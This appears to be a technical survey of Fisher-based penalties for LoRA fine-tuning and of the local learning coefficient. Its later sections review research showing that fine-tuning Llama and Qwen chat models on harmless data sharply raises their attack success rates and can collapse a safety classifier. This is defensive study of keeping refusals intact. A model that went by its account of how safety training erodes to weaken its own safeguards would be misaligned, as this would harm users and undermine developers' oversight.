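LoRA leaves a layer's original weight matrix W unchanged and adds an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

Many pairs of factors give the same product, because replacing B by BM⁻¹ and A by MA leaves BA unchanged for any invertible 16 by 16 matrix M. Since M has 256 entries, the Fisher matrix for a trained adapter's factors has at least 256 null directions for each weight matrix, whatever the data. It is therefore singular even if the Fisher matrix for W is not.

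The usual starting point is far more degenerate. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that training usually begins with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. If g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output and x is the layer's input, the gradient is g(Ax)ᵀ for B and Bᵀgxᵀ for A. Because B is zero, the gradient for A is zero on every example. Every Fisher entry for A is therefore also zero, so all 65,536 weights of A can change without any penalty.

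A layer with a single weight, y = (w + ba)x, starts with a = 1 and b = 0. The Fisher entry is 0 for a and 1 for b, so a penalty on a and b with λ = 1 is ½b², regardless of a. If training ends at a = 10 and b = 0.1, the effective weight has risen by 1 and the divergence is 0.5, but the penalty is only 0.005, a hundred times too small. Computing the Fisher matrix after some training would avoid the zeros, but the entries would then depend on which of the equivalent pairs (a, b) training had reached. At (10, 0.1) they are 0.01 for a and 100 for b, while at (1, 1) they are both 1.

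A penalty on the product avoids both problems. Write vec(BA) for the entries of BA in one long column, and F_W for the Fisher matrix of the full weights W at their reference values. The penalty is

(λ/2) vec(BA)ᵀ F_W vec(BA)

Every pair of factors with the same product has the same penalty, which is exactly 0.5 in the one-weight example. Chen and Garner's penalties take this form. The drawback is storage, because even a diagonal F_W needs one score for each weight in W, including those the adapter never trains.

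Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, using a pretrained image model. Stability measures how well the model retains its performance on old tasks, and plasticity measures how well it learns new ones.

| Penalty | Final accuracy, % | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 | 0 |
| Product, Fisher from pretrained model only | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 | 1 |
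| Separate factors | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 | 4 |
| Product, Fisher updated after each task | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 | 6 |

Penalising the product instead of the factors B and A raises accuracy by 1.5 points and uses 2 gigabytes more memory. Most of the benefit is in learning new tasks, since the two methods differ by only 0.2 in stability. This fits the algebra, because a diagonal penalty on the trained factors also penalises changes that cancel in the product. Zheng and colleagues attribute the pretrained Fisher's poor result to noise from directions that belong to the frozen weights. A simpler explanation is that a matrix computed before the first task contains no information about the tasks the model has learned since.

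## The local learning coefficient as an alternative measure

The Fisher matrix cannot distinguish a direction that never changes the outputs from one that changes them slowly at first and then quickly. The local learning coefficient (LLC) can, because it depends on how the volume of weight space within the permitted loss shrinks as that loss is lowered. It is therefore a natural candidate to replace or correct Fisher importance scores.

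### Volume and free energy

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near θ∗ whose loss is within ε of the loss at θ∗. Watanabe found how this volume behaves as ε approaches zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^ℓ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent ℓ is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (The usual symbol for the LLC in singular learning theory is λ, but here λ is already the strength of the penalty.) When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^ℓ. Lau and colleagues interpret this as needing ℓ more bits to specify the weights each time the permitted loss is halved.

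In a regular model with d weights, the low-loss set is an ellipsoid. Its width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. The curvatures affect the constant c but not the exponent.

The model y = abx has two weights, but the data constrain only their product. When the true product is 1, the weights near (1, 1) whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip along the curve ab = 1. As ε shrinks, the strip's width decreases in proportion to √ε and its length hardly changes, so the LLC is ½.

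If the true product is 0 and the reference weights are (0, 0), the loss is ½a²b² and the low-loss weights form a cross. In the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, weights with a loss below 0.00005 fill 5.6 per cent of the area, and weights with a loss below a hundredth of that threshold fill 0.79 per cent. The area shrinks by a factor of 7 instead of the 10 that an exponent of ½ alone would give, because the LLC here is ½ with multiplicity 2, and the multiplicity adds a logarithmic factor.

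A model with a single weight w and mean output w², fitted to a true mean of 0, has loss ½w⁴. The interval where the loss is below ε has width proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼. The Fisher matrix at w = 0 is zero because the slope of w² is zero there.

In principle the same calculation works for any analytic loss, after a change to coordinates u in which the loss is a single product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, and the volume element is a product of powers with exponents h₁, h₂ and so on. The LLC is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) among the coordinates that appear in the loss, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For ½a²b² the original coordinates already work, and both give ½.

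Present methods are far from able to find such coordinates for a real network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents what it describes as the first algorithm that always finds the exact learning coefficient for a polynomial loss, but the algorithm only works for models with two weights.

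One clear advantage of the LLC over raw Fisher scores is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove this invariance, which holds because such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two fixed positive numbers. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (½, 2) compute the same function and all have an LLC of ½, but their Fisher scores for a and b differ.

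The exponent also appears in Watanabe's formula for the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, integrated over a neighbourhood of θ∗:

free energy = n L_n(θ∗) + ℓ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here L_n is the average loss on n examples. A weight setting contributes much to the integral only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of those settings is V(1/n), which produces the two logarithmic terms. For a regular model, the formula gives the Bayesian information criterion. It also holds for singular models, where the Laplace approximation fails.

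Low free energy means high posterior probability. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and another has an LLC lower by 10. With 10,000 examples, the first solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 and the second's lower LLC reduces its free energy by 92, so the posterior favours the second. With a million examples, the reductions are 1,000 and 138, so the posterior favours the first. This result concerns Bayesian learning as the amount of data grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the question of when gradient descent moves from one solution to another, which the free energy formula does not answer.

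### What the LLC adds to the Fisher rank

The LLC is at least half the rank of the Fisher matrix F. If loss is the average KL divergence from the reference model's own outputs, the reference weights are an exact minimum, and the matrix of second derivatives there is F. If F has rank r, there are smooth coordinates in which the loss is a sum of r squares plus a function R of the other d − r coordinates. When two parts of a loss depend on separate coordinates, their LLCs add. The squares contribute r/2, and R contributes at least zero. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues use this splitting to derive the bound in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024).

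The same splitting gives an upper bound on the LLC. R has no second-order part and cannot be negative, so it grows at most as fast as a fourth power near the reference weights. Each of its coordinates therefore adds at most ¼ to the LLC. If a model with seven billion weights has a Fisher matrix of rank 50 million, its LLC is between 25 million and about 1.76 billion.

The gap between the LLC and half the rank of the Fisher matrix comes from directions that the matrix does not penalize but that still change the reference outputs. For y = abx, the gap is 0 at (a, b) = (1, 1). It is ½ at the origin when the true value of ab is 0, because the Fisher matrix is zero there.

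The LLC does not detect the other kinds of harmful parameter changes that the Fisher-weighted penalty fails to penalize. The threshold of an inactive ReLU unit adds nothing to the LLC, and neither does a weight that affects the output only on inputs outside the reference data. In the two-parameter family that Ji and colleagues constructed, the LLC is always 1, however strongly the parameters interact.

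The gap also disappears when a model is nearly linear in its weights. Cullen and colleagues prove that the LLC of a linearised network is exactly half the rank of a Fisher-type matrix. If a fine-tuning run is short enough for a linear approximation to hold, the LLC would therefore add no information beyond the rank.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by moving the weights at random near θ∗ and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They draw weights from the density

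p(θ) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ∗‖² )

and compute

estimated LLC = nβ ( E[L_n(θ)] − L_n(θ∗) )

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. The second term keeps the draws near θ∗, and γ sets how tightly.

This works because of how the total mass of the density scales with nβ. Without γ, that mass is the integral of exp(−nβK) over a small neighbourhood, where K is the rise in loss. When m is 1, the integral shrinks like (nβ)^(−ℓ), for the same reason that the posterior mass does. The average of K under the density is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to nβ, which is ℓ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives ℓ.

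To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at θ = θ∗.
2. Pick a random batch of examples, record its loss and compute the gradient g of that loss.
3. Add (η/2)[γ(θ∗ − θ) − nβ g] to the weights, where η is the step size, and then add independent Gaussian noise of variance η to each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for thousands of steps, discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract L_n(θ∗) and multiply by nβ.

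Each step costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature hᵢ in direction i. A displacement δ then raises the loss by ½ Σᵢ hᵢδᵢ², and the density becomes

p(δ) ∝ exp( −½ Σᵢ (nβhᵢ + γ) δᵢ² )

The displacements are independent Gaussians with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). Direction i therefore raises the average loss by ½hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and the estimate is

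½ Σᵢ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

With nβ = 1000 and γ = 10, the estimate is 0.995 for curvatures (100, 1, 0) and 0.990 for curvatures (1, 1, 0). The traces of the two matrices are 101 and 2. Increasing one curvature a hundredfold hardly changes the estimate, because the loss rises faster in a steeper direction but the draws also stay closer to θ∗, and these two effects nearly cancel.

The estimate therefore counts constrained directions, meaning those with curvature well above γ/(nβ), which is 0.01 here. If the settings put this threshold far above every curvature, the formula instead reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the Fisher trace.

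A large network may have no natural place for the threshold. Ji and colleagues measured a Fisher spectrum with no gap in Pythia-1B, and with that spectrum, raising nβ/γ by a factor of 100 can multiply the quadratic part of the estimate by about 15.

For non-quadratic losses, the estimate can be far from the true LLC at the same settings. The last column of this table gives the value that perfect sampling would produce with nβ = 1000 and γ = 10.

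| Model and reference weights | Half the Fisher rank | LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, both with curvature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| y = abx at (1, 1), true product 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.50 |
| y = abx at (0, 0), true product 0 | 0 | ½ | 0.26 |
| y = w² at w = 0, true mean 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0.22 |

At the origin of the abx model, the estimate is only about half the true value because the multiplicity of 2 adds a correction that shrinks very slowly, like 1/log(nβ). Even with γ lowered to 1, the estimate would not reach 0.45 until nβ was about 100 million. The estimate is still clearly positive at the origin, although the Fisher matrix is zero there.

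### Accuracy and sensitivity to settings

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation function between them, are the best test of the estimates' accuracy because their learning coefficients are known exactly. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, built random networks of this kind with up to 100 million weights. Their estimates stayed close to the known values across the whole range of sizes, both at the true weights and at weights found by training.

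Another experiment compared the method with an older sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. On a small ReLU network, the two gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that using small batches made little difference there, but the network's true LLC is unknown, so both samplers could be wrong in the same way.

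In a third test, Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions, which leaves the function unchanged. The estimated local learning coefficient stayed constant while the scale varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, and a developer would not know the right adjustment for an ordinary trained network.

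Other tests have been less successful. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated the LLC of linear networks that map 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units. Theory gives 100r − 0.5r², while the fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.429r², ignoring any constant term. At r = 50, the fitted value is about 12 per cent below the theoretical one.

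The same study fitted polynomials to 500 points, with degrees up to about 1,000, and the learning-coefficient estimates fell below half the degree. Weak curvature is a likelier cause than Lakkapragada's explanation, which is that restricting the inputs to an interval creates singularities. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the model is still identifiable. For inputs spread evenly between −½ and ½, the coefficient of x¹⁰ has a curvature of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, far below the threshold of about 0.01 that applies with γ = 1, as in these runs, and the standard temperature for 500 examples. Also, 500 points cannot constrain more than 500 coefficients, whatever the settings.

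Lau and colleagues find that the step size matters most. The estimate is too low when the step size is too small, because the draws do not spread out fully. Too large a step size causes numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make it infinite. A large γ outweighs the effect of the loss. They recommend a step size at which the error-correcting sampler would accept 90 to 95 per cent of steps. Their appendix advises a larger step when acceptance is too low, which looks like a mistake because shorter steps reduce the error. Their advice comes largely from deep linear networks, where the method does best.

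The usual theory sets β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) explain that researchers often choose other values because the sampler behaves better. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an nβ of only 30 for a small language model. Chen and Murfet also prove, under certain assumptions, that the estimate ignores patterns in the data weaker than some threshold, and they describe β as controlling the resolution. A rare behaviour could therefore have no effect on an estimate made on general text, so a developer interested in refusals would need to compute the loss on refusals.

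A reference point that is not a minimum causes a different error. In the quadratic formula with nβ = 1000 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature −0.005 contributes −½ to the estimate, and below −0.01 the Gaussian no longer exists. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates when the draws reach weights with lower loss than the reference point. Ji and colleagues avoid negative estimates by measuring divergence from the checkpoint's outputs, since that divergence cannot be negative.

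They also report that in Pythia-1B, the standard amount of localisation let the draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they localised the draws tightly enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the result. They therefore confined the draws to an explicit region where the predictions are preserved.

No theorem guarantees that the practical estimate converges to the LLC. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that their localising term leaves the exponent unchanged, under conditions on γ that they do not specify. Furman and Lau acknowledge that small batches remove the formal guarantee of correct sampling, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that convergence is hard to judge when the true value is unknown. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the absolute values are accurate in language models, but they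 have reason to think that the estimates are in the right order.

### Why the LLC cannot rank weights

An importance score has to show which weights matter more than others. The LLC of weight i alone, computed with every other weight held fixed, is ½ whenever Fᵢᵢ is positive. A weight with a large Fᵢᵢ therefore gets the same score as one with a very small positive Fᵢᵢ.

At finite nβ and positive γ, the estimate is ½ nβFᵢᵢ/(nβFᵢᵢ + γ), just below the limit of ½. It rises with Fᵢᵢ, so it ranks the weights in the same order as the Fisher diagonal, but the top scores are almost equal. With nβ = 1000 and γ = 10, Fisher entries of 1 and 100 give 0.495 and 0.49995, a difference that sampling noise would easily hide. Recovering the ranking would require lowering nβ or raising γ until the estimate became a noisy version of the Fisher score.

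The single-weight LLC can distinguish between weights whose Fisher entry is zero. It is ¼ for the weight in the model y = w² at w = 0, and 0 for a weight that has no effect on the output.

Like the diagonal Fisher, the LLC of each weight taken alone misses interactions between weights. In y = abx at (1, 1), each weight alone has an LLC of ½, and so do the two together. At the origin, with a true product of 0, each weight alone has an LLC of 0, because moving one while the other stays at zero changes nothing, but the two together have an LLC of ½. The single-weight values therefore sum to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the joint LLC is ½ in both.

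The LLC also does not identify which function a model computes. If the product ab changes from 1 to 2, every output doubles, but the LLC, measured relative to each model's own outputs, stays at ½. A penalty that held the LLC constant would therefore allow this change.

### Versions for components and datasets

Wang and colleagues define two restricted forms of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component and holds the others fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen dataset instead of the training data. Combining the two can show, for example, how tightly a dataset of program code constrains one attention head, a part of a language model that passes information between positions in the text. The estimator needs only small changes so that the random steps apply to the component alone and the examples come from the chosen data.

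They tested these measures on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. They plotted each head's weight-refined LLC over training, and a clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. One group contained induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and another contained heads that had memorised common phrases.

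Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same weight-refined LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on program code. Wang and colleagues removed each head's contribution in turn and examined the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these involved more punctuation and code-like structure. A data-refined LLC can therefore detect specialisation that the value on general text does not show, and one would want an LLC computed on refusals to do the same.

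But a high LLC does not mean a component is important. In the second layer, the heads with the highest values had memorised the most phrases, while heads with low values followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. A simple mechanism can be essential and still have a low LLC, so if refusal depended on one, ranking components by LLC might put that mechanism near the bottom.

Lau and colleagues construct an extreme case to show how much the LLC depends on how a model uses its weights. A single weight w mixes the identity function and a random lookup table in proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The identity is the simpler function, but its LLC is ½, while the lookup table's is 1/16 because small changes in w near zero barely affect the mixture.

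Comparisons confirm that the LLC and the trace measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian marked some of the same stages of training as the LLC, but it did not show one boundary between stages and kept rising late in training, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. The Fisher trace resembled the Hessian trace but was noisier. Estimates of the Hessian's rank were inconclusive, partly because they depended on an arbitrary threshold for counting an eigenvalue as nonzero.

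Cullen and colleagues saw the LLC and the Hessian trace move in opposite directions. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they learn the general rule. Averaged over 100 runs, both measures peaked before the networks learned the rule and then fell. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. This is possible under the quadratic formula if fewer directions are constrained but the remaining ones become steeper.

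Ji and colleagues compared both kinds of measure in Pythia-1B with the effect of removing a component's output. Changes in the Fisher trace between checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in that effect, though much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. The large-nβ version of the estimate, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component. It also tracked the changes across the components as a group, but it did not detect the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket-matching mechanism, possibly because such growth makes existing directions steeper without adding new ones.

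### Susceptibilities

A fine-tuning penalty has to deal with a change in the data, and Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a measure of how a component responds to such a change. When a small share of another dataset is mixed into a general one, the component's susceptibility is the rate at which its average rise in loss changes as that share grows, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues describe it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

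Nobody has to retrain the model to estimate a susceptibility. It equals minus a covariance over draws near the reference weights:

χ = −Cov(φ, L_new − L)

Here φ is the rise in the general loss when only the component's weights move, and L_new is the loss on the added data. The calculation also works for a single token. After a correction for each component's average, a negative value means the component helps predict the token, and a positive value means it hinders the prediction.

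Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with three million weights and the same two-layer design. They computed susceptibilities for many thousands of tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation across heads. A single pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second, so most of the response was common to all the heads. The remaining, much smaller patterns distinguished the induction heads from the others.

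These scores correlated very little with the rise in each token's loss after removing a head. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that susceptibilities are not a substitute for measuring how much the model depends on a head.

A quadratic example shows another limit. Take a single weight, let the general loss have curvature h, and let the new loss have curvature h_new and some slope at the reference weight. The susceptibility works out as

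χ = −½ h (h_new − h) / (nβh + γ)²

The slope of the new loss drops out because draws on either side of the reference weight cancel, even though the slope determines which way fine-tuning first pushes the weight. To this order, a susceptibility measures how the new data would change the constraint on a weight, but does not measure the damage that training on those data would do.

### What an LLC-based penalty would need

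None of these studies trains a model with an LLC or a susceptibility as a penalty. The nearest attempt is *Patterning* (2026), which changes the training data instead. In an artificial task of checking balanced parentheses, it selects between two algorithms by changing the data once, at the start of training, to target their LLCs. Ordinary training settings can also shift the LLC. Lau and colleagues show that a higher learning rate, smaller batches, more momentum and a stronger penalty on weight size each lowered it in an image classifier. Neither result concerns preserving an old behaviour.

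The amount of computation would be a serious obstacle. For the learning-rate tests, Lau and colleagues trained the classifier for 30,000 steps with 512 images per step, and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps. Each estimate used 3,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, so the estimates processed about 12 times as many images as the training itself. Recomputing the LLC at every training step would multiply the work by about 12,000. Estimating it separately for each component would take even more computation.

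The LLC gives one number for a point in weight space, but a penalty needs a value for every displacement from that point, so an LLC estimator that took less compute would not be enough. The penalty should be zero along a curve of equivalent weights and rise as the weights leave the curve, reflecting both how steeply the loss rises and whether it rises as a second, fourth or higher power. It also has to cover combinations of weights. Adding a fourth-order term for each weight separately would work for the model y = w², but it would not capture the loss ½a²b², which contains neither a⁴ nor b⁴.

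The KL divergence itself is an existing penalty that meets these requirements on the reference data, provided it is recomputed during training instead of replaced by a quadratic formula. In the two-weight model it is ½(ab − 1)². Adding it to the new loss ½(a − 2)² with any positive weight λ puts the minimum at (2, ½), where both losses are zero. The full Fisher penalty instead led to (2, 0), and the diagonal Fisher penalty led to a compromise.

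To penalise the KL divergence directly, the developer must keep the reference inputs and either the old model or its outputs, and run the new model on those inputs throughout training. Distillation works this way, and replay does something similar with the original labels. A Fisher penalty needs the reference data only once, so the developer does not have to store the data or keep running the new model on them. Neither penalty covers inputs that the reference data do not represent.

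The LLC estimator could still help a developer decide whether a Fisher penalty is safe. Ji and colleagues evaluate the quadratic approximation on the same draws as the actual divergence, which separates the part of each estimate due to curvature from the rest. At the origin of the abx model, with nβ = 1000 and γ = 10, the quadratic part would be 0 and the full estimate 0.26. A developer who found a gap like that before fine-tuning would have reason to compare outputs directly.

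## The Fisher geometry of refusal in language models

A safety Fisher's ability to protect a model's refusals depends on how many directions it singles out and whether those directions stay sensitive as the weights change. Guo, Chen and colleagues studied both questions in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They gave the model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a standard benchmark that the model answers unsafely, as judged by another AI model.

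### A concentrated matrix

For each weight matrix in each layer, Guo and colleagues estimated two empirical Fishers, one for safety from 100 harmful requests with refusals and one for science from 100 science questions with correct answers. They computed the 64 largest eigenvalues of each. In the original chat model, the top eigenvalue accounts for 0.491 of the measured total for safety and 0.271 for science. The top five account for 0.657 for safety and 0.516 for science. The gap is widest in the second-to-last layer, where the top eigenvalue accounts for 0.718 for safety and 0.223 for science.

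A hundred gradients span at most 100 directions, so some concentration is inevitable. This limit doesn't explain the difference between safety and science, which may come from the texts as much as from the model, because refusals resemble each other and similar answers give similar gradients. If 100 gradients have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine of 0.37, the top eigenvalue is 49 per cent of the sum of the top 64. With a cosine of 0.18, it is 27 per cent. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push a model in almost the same direction, so a single general refusal can replace a whole batch.

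A useful control would be 100 harmless questions that all receive the same stock answer. If their Fisher matrix were equally concentrated, we could infer little about safety from the concentration.

### Flat geometry or confident refusals

The extra safety training lowered the top eigenvalues of the safety Fisher about a hundredfold in most layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter. In the last matrix of each feed-forward block, fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples then lowered the top eigenvalue further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the top eigenvalue of the science Fisher in the final layer only 1.2-fold.

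The flattening did not make refusals durable. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 0 to 85.7 per cent in the model trained on 256. In the original model, without the extra training, it rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent.

The hundredfold fall also has a simpler explanation. An empirical Fisher gives almost no weight to examples that the model fits well, and the 100 safety inputs came from the safety training data. Suppose that training reduced the probability of anything other than the refusal from 0.1 to 0.01. In the two-class model, the empirical Fisher would fall by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, even if the logits' sensitivity to the weights did not change.

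Computing two other matrices would distinguish between the explanations. One is the exact Fisher, averaged over the model's own next-token probabilities at each position in the refusal. The other is JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. JᵀJ does not include errors or probabilities, so confidence alone cannot change it.

| Matrix | Fall if only confidence rises, ε from 0.1 to 0.01 | Fall if logits become ten times less sensitive |
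|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 100 times | 100 times |
| Exact Fisher | 9 times | 100 times |
| JᵀJ | None | 100 times |

Both should use harmful requests held out from the safety training, so that memorised refusals do not affect the result. This test is inferred from the algebra. Guo and colleagues define the safety Fisher with the model's own outputs, but they estimate the empirical Fisher.

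Confidence could also explain part of the later rise. Once fine-tuning has made refusals unlikely, the same refusals produce large errors, and the empirical Fisher grows. The science model still answered 77.4 per cent of its questions correctly, down from 90.9, so its errors would be expected to grow less. If so, the 11.2-fold rise results partly from lost refusals. Measurements at several points during fine-tuning would show whether the empirical Fisher rises before refusals are lost.

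Confidence does not explain the whole pattern. A larger error on one token multiplies that token's gradient by the same factor in every layer, so it cannot alone raise the Fisher values in the final layer and lower them in the middle ones. Errors might have shifted between tokens that depend on different layers, or the layers' sensitivities might have changed. The uneven change is therefore better evidence for a change in geometry than the nearly uniform fall that preceded it.

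### Where refusal breaks

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to connect its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal. In their account, fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this connection near the output but leaves the representation in place.

They first decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the final state. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's state at one layer with the aligned model's state on the same prompt. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. The reverse replacement made the aligned model score compliant words above refusal words.

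This does not show that the fault is in the final layer. Copying that layer's output copies nearly everything that determines the first word, wherever the difference arose, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to word scores come after it. A better test would exchange only what the final layer adds to the state, or only that layer's weights.

The recovery results are better evidence that the representation survives. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the other model, without changing any weights. But a model that has begun with an apology may also refuse harmless requests, so the prefix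 test needs to include them for comparison.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained linear classifiers on the internal states of eight aligned chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the classifiers unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data.

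The classifiers worked as well as before at the last token of the request in every version, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 per cent in the other versions. The result was weaker for requests from unfamiliar sources, where versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation at the last token of the request. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since a classifier can detect information that the model does not use.

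These results support the claim that the representation is preserved, but not that the fault is confined to the last layer. The two groups of models began to diverge between 30 and 69 per cent of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. A safety penalty restricted to the final layers would leave many of the layers involved unprotected.

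Models built only to classify content may fail differently. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning the safety classifier Granite Guardian on harmless data destroyed its internal boundary between harmful and harmless content, and its refusal rate fell from 85 per cent to zero.

### The limits of gentler training

If sensitivity near the output is the weak point, methods that limit sharp changes should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which computes gradients at slightly perturbed weights so that training favours flat regions of the loss. These are the attack success rates for Llama, in per cent, after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples.

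| Model | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 67.3 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 49.4 |

LoRA helps a great deal at 100 examples and less at 5,000. ASAM helps only modestly in Llama but more in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it cut the rate after 100 examples from 64–72 per cent to 19–33 per cent.

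Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to reduced sharpness, but they report attack success rates and benchmark scores for the two methods, not Fisher eigenvalues. LoRA may simply have changed the model less. It also preserved general knowledge better. The original Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6 to 68.2 per cent with LoRA and to 55.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

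That last figure also weakens the claim that harmless fine-tuning damages safety while leaving other abilities mostly intact. Fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the three Llama models' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, so the models lost between 31 and 42 per cent of their advantage over guessing. Qwen's score fell by only 3 to 5 points, and the contrast with safety is much clearer there.

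### How training could bend towards sensitive directions

Avoiding fine-tuning examples whose gradients most obviously conflict with safety does not protect refusals. Such conflict is a popular explanation for lost refusals, which Guo and colleagues tested by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate still reached 53 to 55 per cent with one selection method and 62 to 71 per cent with another.

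The simplest Fisher account does not easily explain such cases. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) uses the quadratic estimate of the damage, under which the safe weight changes form an ellipsoid around the aligned weights. A developer could compare the first fine-tuning gradient with the sensitive directions and go ahead if they barely overlap. In February 2026 a research team argued that this check gives false reassurance, because the training path can start outside the sensitive directions and curve into them.

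The team first considers random updates, which have about d/n of their squared length in any d chosen directions out of n. For 100 sensitive directions in a model with three billion weights, this share is about three parts in 100 million. If updates were random, almost any fine-tuning run would therefore be harmless. Many runs are harmful, so the updates must have some structure.

Let F be the safety Fisher at the aligned weights θ∗, and let P be the projection onto its d leading eigenvectors. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ∗ and H that loss's matrix of second derivatives. The theory requires three conditions:

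1. The d leading eigenvalues of F are all above some positive level, and the others add up to at most a small number ζ.
2. The first update nearly avoids the sensitive directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ζ.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss couples to the sensitive directions, so that ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ c for some positive c.

The drift theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes too, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg:

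θ(t) − θ∗ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

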